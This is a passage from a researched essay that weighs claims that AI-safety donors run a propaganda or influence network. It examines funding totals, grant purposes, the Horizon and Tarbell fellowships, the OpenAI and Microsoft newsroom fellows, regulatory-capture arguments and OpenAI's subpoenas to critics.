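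Adding funders' totals together can also count the same dollar twice, because funders give to each other. In 2023 the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and made about $4.3 million in AI safety grants. About two thirds of the LTFF's grants concerned AI, so adding its $4.3 million to Open Philanthropy's $46 million for the year probably counts roughly $2 million twice. FLI has also contributed to SFF's grants, so Weiss-Blatt's billion may count some of FLI's money twice, once when FLI received it and again when SFF gave it away.

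The overlap looks small over the longer period. The LTFF's AI grants since 2017 total about $10 million, so removing them all would cut the $431 million by only 2%. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a July 2026 survey of the main funders, also warns that some money may be counted more than once, but says this makes little difference to the overall picture. Buterin's gift is a far bigger problem for the billion-dollar total than double counting.

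### What the grants pay for

Many projects on Open Philanthropy's grant lists are clearly not messaging. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $615,000 for the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to work on cryptographic proofs for auditing AI systems securely. Open Philanthropy also gave ETH Zürich $130,000 to test whether AI agents can break published defences. In 2024, about $19 million (68%) of the $28 million in technical grants went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do.

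The funding also pays for policy work. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, received almost $3 million in general support in February 2025. Other grants support field-building, which means recruiting and training new people. Open Philanthropy gave about $1 million to a programme that teaches the engineering skills needed for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

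Funding for public communication is harder to find, partly because Coefficient Giving has no separate heading for it. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, its capacity-building programme covers "media" along with mentorship, events and career advice. The clearest examples are two grants to Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos. Longterm Wiki's *AI Standards Lab*, a page that also lists other grants by Coefficient Giving, records $3 million for short videos in 2022 and $1.7 million for video production in 2023. Kurzgesagt makes videos on many subjects, so counting all of this money as funding for messaging about AI favours the critics' case.

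The next table compares a narrow count, which includes only media for the public, with a broad count, which adds any group whose grant mentions advocacy. The broad count includes each grant in full, even when advocacy is only part of the recipient's work.

| Open Philanthropy grant | Public media only | Public media and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzgesagt, videos | $4.7 million | $4.7 million |
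| Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group | – | $3.0 million |
| Global Shield, advocacy on global catastrophic risks | – | $2.3 million |
| CAIS, for research, field-building and advocacy | – | $1.9 million |
| Total | $4.7 million | $11.9 million |
| As a share of $336 million | 1.4% | 3.5% |

These percentages are minimums. Open Philanthropy had given CAIS earlier support, for example, and other recipients of general grants surely spend some of the money on publicity. Some of the grants in the table also came after the period that the $336 million covers. Still, the broad figure would have to be fourteen times as large before advocacy and public media made up half of the total. The Kurzgesagt grants may not be in the $336 million, since they do not seem to have come from the AI budget. Calculating what Open Philanthropy spent on public messaging would therefore mean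 removing most of the AI safety total and adding any relevant grants from its other programmes.

Newer grants follow the same pattern, at least among those the funder chooses to publicise. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It also describes grants of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, $68 million to Epoch AI and $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians who want to work on safety. Of these recipients, Epoch AI comes closest to public communication, because it publishes data on AI progress. If its whole grant counted as messaging, that would be about 22% of the four grants' $308 million total.

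A critic can object that research is often useful for persuasion. A test showing that a model can help with a cyberattack is a scientific result that may also alarm a senator. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker defended the organization's spending on evaluations partly by arguing that the results could make people more willing to adopt safeguards. This is a fair reason to think that the public-media figure understates the money's influence, but it doesn't justify calling the research propaganda.

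For most of this period, donors were also trying to reach elite institutions rather than the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and grants that urged these institutions to take existential risk seriously. It described social-media videos as a change of strategy. The earlier spending was still meant to persuade, and it might affect the law sooner than a popular video would. But Sacks's claim was about the general public, most of whom have presumably never read a think-tank paper on AI.

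### Influence without instructions

A better argument for critics than the charge of paid propaganda is that donors can change what the public hears from experts without anyone giving or following orders. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe. Donors pay ten of those 20 to study the danger full time, and nobody pays the other 80 to study whether the 20 are wrong. Within a few years there are ten specialists in AI catastrophe, all of them sincerely worried. Journalists and officials who want an expert will call one of the ten, so the public will hear from worried experts even though none of the 100 researchers has changed their mind.

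Safety funding is concentrated enough for this to happen. Open Philanthropy supplied 78% of the $431 million above. Its share was lower in 2024, at 57% of the $111.2 million that *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts. About a fifth of that year's money came from the US National Science Foundation and programmes funded by AI companies. For 2026, the estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy (which mostly advises other donors) and the OpenAI Foundation (which owns a large stake in OpenAI) together account for nearly 90% of the total. These estimates are rough. The Longview figure, for instance, is double what it moved in the first half of the year.

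The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is open about its role in building the field. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that infrastructure such as Redwood Research and similar groups "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He added that people with such expertise could later work for regulators. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help create organisations that it thinks should exist. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

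The evaluations grants show how this can work. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that 68% of the technical money had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied on the same post that many of those grants came from one call for proposals. Researchers did not need to be told to work on evaluations because they could see that money was available, and some who might have worked on something else presumably applied. The same choice by a funder with a smaller share of the field would have had much less effect.

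More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that money from EA sources was also skewing how policymakers in Washington discuss AI safety.

The usual reply is that funders choose people who already hold the view. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes looking for capable people "with a passion for" making the long-term effects of AI beneficial, meaning people who cared before they applied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, was warning about AI before Open Philanthropy existed.

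This is a good answer to the claim that the recipients changed their opinions for money, but it doesn't do much to answer the argument about the 100 researchers, which depends on donors choosing people who already agree with them. A better reply to that argument is that concern is common well outside the funded groups. The surveys described earlier found it among machine-learning researchers, most of whom had no obvious tie to these donors. So donors probably did not create the concern, though they may well have decided how many people could work on it full time and which solutions got the most attention.

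The donors also disagree about what to do. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. Open Philanthropy has funded alignment research at AI companies, and Schmidt Sciences, another funder of safety research, also pays for work that makes AI more capable. People in the field clearly have room to argue about whether to slow AI down. Someone who wants to show that the whole worry is misplaced would probably find less money, although the AI industry has a strong incentive to fund that work and could easily afford it.

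More donors may not bring more variety. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* (2026) predicts that well over $100 billion will go to philanthropy once OpenAI and Anthropic go public and their employees can sell shares. That would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but many of the new donors would come from two companies in the same city, where people have discussed the same risks for years.

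### From a total to the five claims

The totals strongly support the claim about money. A small number of donors pay for most of the organised work on existential risk from AI, and one of them pays for more than all the others combined. But the totals don't show that the money went mainly to advocacy, and the grant lists suggest that most of it went elsewhere.

The totals are much weaker evidence of coordination. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes hundreds of organisations, and she concludes that the movement is "a top down one" rather than grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". A shared funder is compatible with both descriptions. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, written in 2023, describes Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, the group that includes the LTFF, trying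 to become more independent of each other.

Weiss-Blatt could calculate her total because the funders publish their grants, though their lists are incomplete. *AI safety funder bulletin* could not determine how much Coefficient Giving had spent on AI safety grants that it did not make public. Weiss-Blatt offers stronger evidence of concealment in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, where she quotes EA members who wanted to attract newcomers with global poverty and introduce AI later. One was Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2015 that supporters of AI risk charities "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Newcomers who had joined to fight malaria had reason to feel misled. But a movement that was keeping quiet about AI in public can hardly have been running a public scare campaign about it, so this evidence fits badly with the idea that all the money since 2014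 was for propaganda.

The totals can't show whether anyone was insincere, since sincere and cynical people would look the same in a grant database. They also can't show that the spending made the public afraid. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the fears these donors are known for. Weiss-Blatt seems to agree, at least about extinction. In a 2026 issue of her newsletter, which Reletter's *AI PANIC* summarises, she wrote that years of "human extinction" narratives had "failed to resonate with the public" and that the people behind them were changing their message. The new message may work better, but in 2025 Sacks had cited her research to explain why Americans already distrusted AI.

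## Donor-paid fellows in government offices and newsrooms

Some critics focus on individual salaries rather than total funding. Donors who worry about AI pay for specialists in congressional offices and reporters in newsrooms, where the public expects people to serve no outside interest. Most of the complaints concern the Horizon fellowship in Washington and the Tarbell fellowship for journalists.

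### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains the fellows and helps them find hosts. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees helping to develop AI rules.

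Politico described the fellows as "closely tied to a powerful influence network" that wanted Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared that Congress would then neglect more immediate rules for technology companies, and many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. The arrangement was legal because, according to Lazzaro, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the fellows' salaries.

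Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it would refuse money from any donor who wanted to use the fellowship to obtain a particular policy. Fellows trained part-time for about ten weeks, then talked to possible hosts until both sides agreed on a match. Each fellow and host decided together what the fellow would work on. One fellow studied biotechnology research in Russia, and another helped run a government programme that gave out free COVID tests. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year.

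The fellowship is older than Horizon, however. Open Philanthropy incubated it and spent almost $3 million on its first class. The original call for applicants, on Open Philanthropy's own website, offered "a full-time, fully-funded fellowship" and named congressional and executive branch offices as possible hosts. That page makes Horizon look less independent, but it also makes it hard to argue that Open Philanthropy acted "covertly", as Lazzaro put it.

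The later money is harder to trace. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of it. Nearly 60% of the total came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The filings name the charity but not the donor, so this money may have come partly from Moskovitz and Tuna, or entirely from people who disagree with them. The concealment claim therefore has some substance here, although Americans use these funds routinely and they are not a sign of a plot.

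### Did the fellows change policy?

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focuses on export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

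Fellows do sometimes work on policies that their donors care about, but it is much less clear whether the donors caused those policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, so a fellow there would probably study them whoever paid the salary. National security hawks have their own reasons to keep chips from China, and a senator with those views would not need a fellow to suggest the idea. Better evidence of influence would be a clause that a fellow drafted against the office's first inclination, or a message from Horizon asking for one, but the newspaper had neither. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

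The placements don't look partisan either. The Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also recruited fellows.

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project on Government Oversight, thinks it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, whatever the fellows believe. His objection doesn't depend on proof that the funder gave them instructions, because conflict-of-interest rules exist to prevent situations in which outsiders can't tell whether someone acted for the employer or the donor. But Stretton described the fellows as staff of the AI industry, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that they belong to a movement against it.

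Industry money also reached the same offices. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* recounts a December 2023 Politico report that technology companies were indirectly paying for AI specialists in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists the offices that took the society's six AI fellows, including those of Senators Heinrich and Rounds. Both senators therefore had help from a programme backed by safety donors and from one backed by Microsoft and Google, so anyone who argues that a paid fellow captures an office would have to explain which programme captured theirs.

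The programme kept growing after Politico's report. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises a 2027 class with base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade. Horizon says it has more than 100 other fellows and alumni, and that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles. A former fellow on a government salary no longer depends on the donor, although the donor's money may have got them the job.

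In 2026 Horizon also started a Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in executive branch offices that deal with AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists starting salaries of $170,000 for fellows and $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023 Zwetsloot had warned against paying so much that the programme attracted people who would never accept a government salary. The new programme has a different purpose, to fill urgent gaps, but his warning seems to apply to it too.

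Horizon has also moved closer to conservatives. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised an event that Horizon ran with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Some past workshop participants later joined that fellowship.

Congress has few alternatives to these fellows. In October 2026, no member of the House seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Republican, was about to recruit the first. The article appeared in *Transformer*, which belongs to the Tarbell Center. The shortage supports Horizon's case that offices need the help, but also the critics' case, because a fellow who is the only person in an office who understands AI could have a good deal of influence without trying to.

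### How the Tarbell fellowship works

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, does something similar for newsrooms. Its fellowship works as follows:

1. Early and mid-career journalists apply. An advertisement that the Tarbell Center posted on the EA movement's online forum describes ideal applicants as people who hope to make journalism their profession and are already "thinking deeply" about what transformative AI could mean.
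2. Tarbell chooses among them, by its own account for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".
3. It trains the fellows in AI and places each of them in a newsroom for nine months of a twelve-month programme.
4. It pays them a stipend of up to $70,000.
5. The newsroom's editors assign and edit the stories.

Seven journalists took part in the Tarbell Center's fellowship in 2024 and 16 in 2025. In a fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center (2025) said it planned for 20 in 2026. Hosts have included Bloomberg, the *Guardian*, NBC News, the *Los Angeles Times*, *The Verge* and the *South China Morning Post*, and *Time* has had four fellows. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest donor. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FLI and the grants programme of Scott Alexander's blog.

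Tarbell is open about its views on AI. Its appeal says that advanced AI might arrive in five to 20 years and could bring mass unemployment, engineered pandemics or a loss of human control. It wants reporters to treat AI with at least the urgency of climate change, and lists reporters' scepticism about such risks among the reasons newsrooms cover the subject badly. The forum advertisement told effective altruists that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Tarbell is therefore trying to affect public debate. It defends this by saying that it pays for more and better-informed reporting and leaves the conclusions to the reporters.

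### The NBC News disclosure

In the autumn of 2025, NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow reporting that OpenAI had sent legal demands to nonprofits that had criticised it. In the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC, pointing out that Tarbell takes money from FLI, one of the nonprofits in the story. NBC then added a note about the connection to its article.

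OpenAI had a fair point, because the first version of the article did not tell readers that a group in the story helped to fund the organisation that paid its author. Tarbell's donor list was public, but few readers look up who funds a reporter's stipend. NBC should have published the note with the article, and the concealment claim holds to a small extent for the period before the note appeared.

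The complaint doesn't show that the story was wrong. Tani writes that OpenAI was frustrated with who had paid for the reporting, not with the reporting itself. The company declined to comment on the fellowship or its complaint. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the work "instead of addressing the factual findings". Anyone can check whether a nonprofit received a legal demand, because the nonprofit has the document.

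FLI's link to this article was also fairly distant. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records a $150,000 grant for a different programme, Tarbell Grants, which pays established journalists for individual projects. The disclosure was still right, because money for one programme can free up money for another. The grant's wording is more useful to critics than the complaint was. FLI funded reporting on "current & future harms from AI", so a donor chose the subject, and chose harms over benefits, before any journalist had proposed a story.

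Tani found no sign that donors had interfered with fellows' work. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and *The Verge*'s parent company said fellows answered to the newsroom's own editors, though none would discuss it on the record. Fellows had written favourable stories about AI, and critical ones about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, had previously been executive editor of *Time*, one of the host newsrooms. Such connections look suspicious, but they are common in a small industry.

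Even so, Tani advised editors to "think twice" about journalists paid by an outside organisation with a point of view, because trust in the media is low. Semafor had itself taken a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani also asked an expert on media ethics for an opinion, but the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

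### What the firewall leaves out

Tarbell says that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from what fellows write, and that it never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". Such promises are normal in nonprofit journalism. AJI, the institute behind the news site NOTUS, follows an industry standard that lets newsrooms accept donations for coverage of specific topics as long as they keep control of the content. Foundations have given $11 billion to nonprofit journalism worldwide since 2009, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, so newsrooms have a lot of donor influence to guard against.

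A firewall only stops influence after the funder has chosen whom to pay. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in a partisan newsletter hostile to AI safety groups, makes this objection at length about Tarbell's project grants, which by the newsletter's calculation average more than $7,600 per published article. A panel of judges scores the proposals, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. On this argument, an organisation that can choose among reporters doesn't need to edit them, because it can pick those who would have written the story it wanted anyway. The argument doesn't depend on orders to reporters, and the newsletter concedes that nobody has found a memo containing any.

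The argument about the 100 researchers also applies to journalists, and it is a good one. Tarbell may sincerely ignore ideology when it judges applicants. But people who have spent years "thinking deeply" about transformative AI probably worry about it more than the average reporter, so a test of knowledge could select for worry without anyone intending it. The forum advertisement would have had a similar effect, since most of the forum's readers already took the danger seriously.

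In the fellowship, unlike the grants, a second organisation, the newsroom, decides whether to host a fellow and which stories to run, and it can end the arrangement, as Semafor did. But the subsidy affects those decisions. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. An editor who is losing staff and can get a free reporter to cover AI will probably publish more about AI, even if every story is fair.

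Tarbell publishes *Transformer* itself, without an outside host. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, that its funders have no say in its editorial decisions, and that the publication holds some "core views" about AI. Readers of *Transformer* can therefore know who funds it and what opinions it holds. The fellowship raises the harder problem because its stories appear under the names of newspapers and broadcasters that readers already trust.

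In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 it had raised through the funding platform Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former associate of Sam Bankman-Fried.

### OpenAI and Microsoft's newsroom fellows

OpenAI had begun paying for newsroom fellows of its own a year before it complained to NBC. OpenAI (2024) announced that it and Microsoft would each give $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits to a programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. Five news organisations received money to hire an AI fellow for two years. The Lenfest Institute (2025) later added five more, including ProPublica and Boston Globe Media.

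| | Tarbell fellowship | Lenfest AI fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Coefficient Giving and other safety donors | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Money | Up to $70,000 for each fellow | Up to $10 million for the programme, half of it in software credits |
| Length | Nine months in the newsroom | Two years |
| Who chooses the fellow | Tarbell, with a newsroom that agrees to act as host | The newsroom |
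| Usual work | Reporting on AI | Building AI tools for the newsroom and its business side |

OpenAI and Microsoft together gave the Lenfest program $2.5 million a year in cash, more than the $1.12 million that sixteen Tarbell fellows on the maximum stipend would have cost in 2025. But most of the Lenfest fellows don't report the news. The fellow at the *Seattle Times* was to work on advertising sales, and the one at the *Minnesota Star Tribune* on summaries and search. ProPublica's fellow is a partial exception, because the job would involve sorting tips from the public and might also include helping with investigations.

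The Lenfest programme therefore gives OpenAI much less influence over individual stories. The greater danger is that a newspaper that takes OpenAI's money and uses its software will hesitate to investigate the company. No evidence has emerged that any of the ten has done so. The *Philadelphia Inquirer*, which published the account of safety donors' changing strategy described earlier, was among the first five to receive money. That is not a good reason to dismiss the account, but readers might have wanted to know about the funding, as NBC's readers would have.

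### Does the money change the coverage?

The Washington Examiner made the most direct attempt to find out in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed what the 2025 fellows had published and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Fellows also wrote about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bias and the electricity that data centres use. Some stories were positive. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later that flattery from chatbots might harm people's mental health.

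The review had no comparison group, so it can't show that the money made a difference. AI reporters on ordinary salaries also write about deepfakes and data centres. The newspaper itself noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every editor a reason to run alarming stories even without donor money. Most of the topics on its list are present-day harms, which Politico's sources in 2023 had accused Open Philanthropy's network of crowding out.

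A better test would compare fellows' articles with those that staff reporters on the same desk wrote about AI in the same months. Readers who didn't know which were which could score them for accuracy, tone and choice of sources. A researcher would also need each fellow's work from before the fellowship to separate the effect of the stipend from that of selection. Neither Tarbell nor any of its critics discussed here has offered such a comparison. There is no good evidence on whether funded coverage of AI differs from unfunded coverage.

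Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, praised Tarbell's journalists in a comment on Tarbell's fundraising appeal. He wrote that they had read the papers they asked about, put critical questions to him and made fewer factual errors than most reporters he dealt with. He added that in calling them "better" he did not mean that they shared his opinion. But he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, and he works on the problem its donors care about.

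### "Everyone in the article"

Brian Chau, who campaigns against AI regulation, has gone further than OpenAI did by claiming that "doomer" donors had paid everyone in one *Guardian* article. This is plausible for the reporter, who could have been a Tarbell fellow, since the newspaper has hosted some. But "everyone" also includes the people quoted, and a single person without such funding would make the claim false. Checking it means finding out who employs each person, whether a safety donor paid them or paid their institution for something else, and whether the money arrived before or after they formed their opinion. A professor whose university once received a grant for cryptography, for example, has not been paid to warn about AI. The claim is unproven unless these checks have been done for everyone in the article.

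Even if the claim were true, it would be weaker evidence than it seems. So few donors fund the field that a reporter who calls specialists in AI risk will mostly reach people with some connection to those donors. Suppose that 70% of the specialists have one. If reporters chose each source independently, all five people quoted in an article would have a connection about 17% of the time. A critic who read 100 such articles could expect to find about 17 in which every source had a connection, even if no donor had ever suggested a source to a journalist.

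## The claim that warnings serve company interests

AI companies that warn about AI also have products to sell and rivals to beat. In one week of October 2025, two influential people argued that warnings about AI were serving a company's interests. David Sacks said Anthropic was spreading fear to win rules that would hurt smaller firms. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suspected that a rival was behind his company's nonprofit critics. OpenAI had subpoenaed these groups for documents, and Kwon defended this by asking who funded them and whether they were coordinating.

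Sacks was responding to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in an essay the day before. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups.

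Regulatory capture is when a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. In AI, it would work through fixed costs. If a law makes every AI developer employ a compliance team at $3 million a year, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with revenue of $5 million may have to close. A large company could therefore welcome a law that costs it money if the law hurts its rivals more.

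Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal a week later in which he sided with Vice President JD Vance's view of AI, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because they were among its most important customers. That is a good answer for firms that build on Anthropic's models, but not for those that want to compete with them. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so anyone who judges arguments by motive would also have to ask what he gains from lighter rules.

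### Baptists, bootleggers and free advertising

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, had made Sacks's argument more than two years earlier, in a June 2023 essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Andreessen's Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. He added that people who receive a salary or grants for spreading panic are probably bootleggers too.

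Andreessen had some reason for suspicion. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked senators to set up an agency to license the most capable AI models. In October 2023 Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. His departure suggests that not all of the fear came from companies, though one resignation can't refute a claim about what they do.

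Critics on the left complained instead that the fear is advertising. A company that warns that its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a salesman's claims but treats them as bad news. When FLI published its letter in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that attention belonged on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. These critics thought fear would let companies escape necessary regulation, whereas Andreessen thought it would bring too much. Their claim that extinction talk distracts people from present harms has so far found little support in experiments.

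The advertising theory does not easily explain the origin of the warnings, some of which predate the companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. The theory better explains how companies use the fear once they have something to sell.

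### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The subpoenas came out of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competitor, had brought to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, by the journalist Hayden Field (2025), lists seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas: The Midas Project, Encode, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The NBC News story that OpenAI complained about also reported on demands like these.

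OpenAI asked for much more than the groups' links to Musk. It wanted the names of all the Midas Project's donors, with dates and amounts, and every document the group held about OpenAI's governance. The Midas Project had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI's history and organised an open letter that drew more than 10,000 signatures. Tyler Johnston, its only employee, told Field that he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk, but that the group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty". Kwon had described the group as "suddenly newly formed". Johnston answered that it was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

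OpenAI also asked Encode for its documents about SB 53, a California safety law that Encode had helped to pass. It asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for documents about two other bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. These requests are harder to justify. An email from Musk's staff about a bill would have been relevant, but OpenAI could have asked for that without demanding everything a group had written while lobbying.

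OpenAI asked Encode for any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. It asked about Zuckerberg because Musk had reportedly tried to involve him in a bid for OpenAI in February 2025. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the documents didn't exist, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*. The San Francisco Foundation received similar questions, although its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

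Kwon replied that there was "quite a lot more to the story". He said that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring, and that the other groups had also opposed it and might have had Musk's backing. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also calls it standard procedure for a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena, as happened to Calvin during dinner. Kwon's point about the brief is reasonable, since a group that intervenes in a lawsuit can expect questions about its interest in the outcome. He also had some reason to question FLI, because Musk was one of its early donors. For the others, his public case rested mostly on their agreement with Musk about the restructuring. That is weak evidence of a link, especially as some recipients had also campaigned against Musk.

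In August 2025 a judge reconsidered an earlier decision to let OpenAI look into Musk's takeover plans, citing the range of material it was "attempting to drive through this opening". Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and ruled that questions about Meta and Zuckerberg must wait. In April 2026 Kwon asked two state attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit the following month, Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

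None of this has confirmed that Musk was coordinating the nonprofits. A subpoena can reach emails and contracts that never appear in a grant database, so OpenAI was better placed to find secret coordination than any other critic of AI safety groups. Yet no public document seems to show Musk or Zuckerberg directing any of the seven. This is evidence against Kwon's theory, but it isn't decisive, because Johnston, for one, avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, and other documents may still be confidential. The verdict doesn't settle the question, because the jury was judging Musk's claims against OpenAI, not the funding of OpenAI's critics.

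James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the groups would face large legal bills whether they complied with the subpoenas or fought them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

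### How the companies treated safety bills

If companies spread fear to win burdensome rules, they ought to support such rules when legislators propose them. California gave them two chances.

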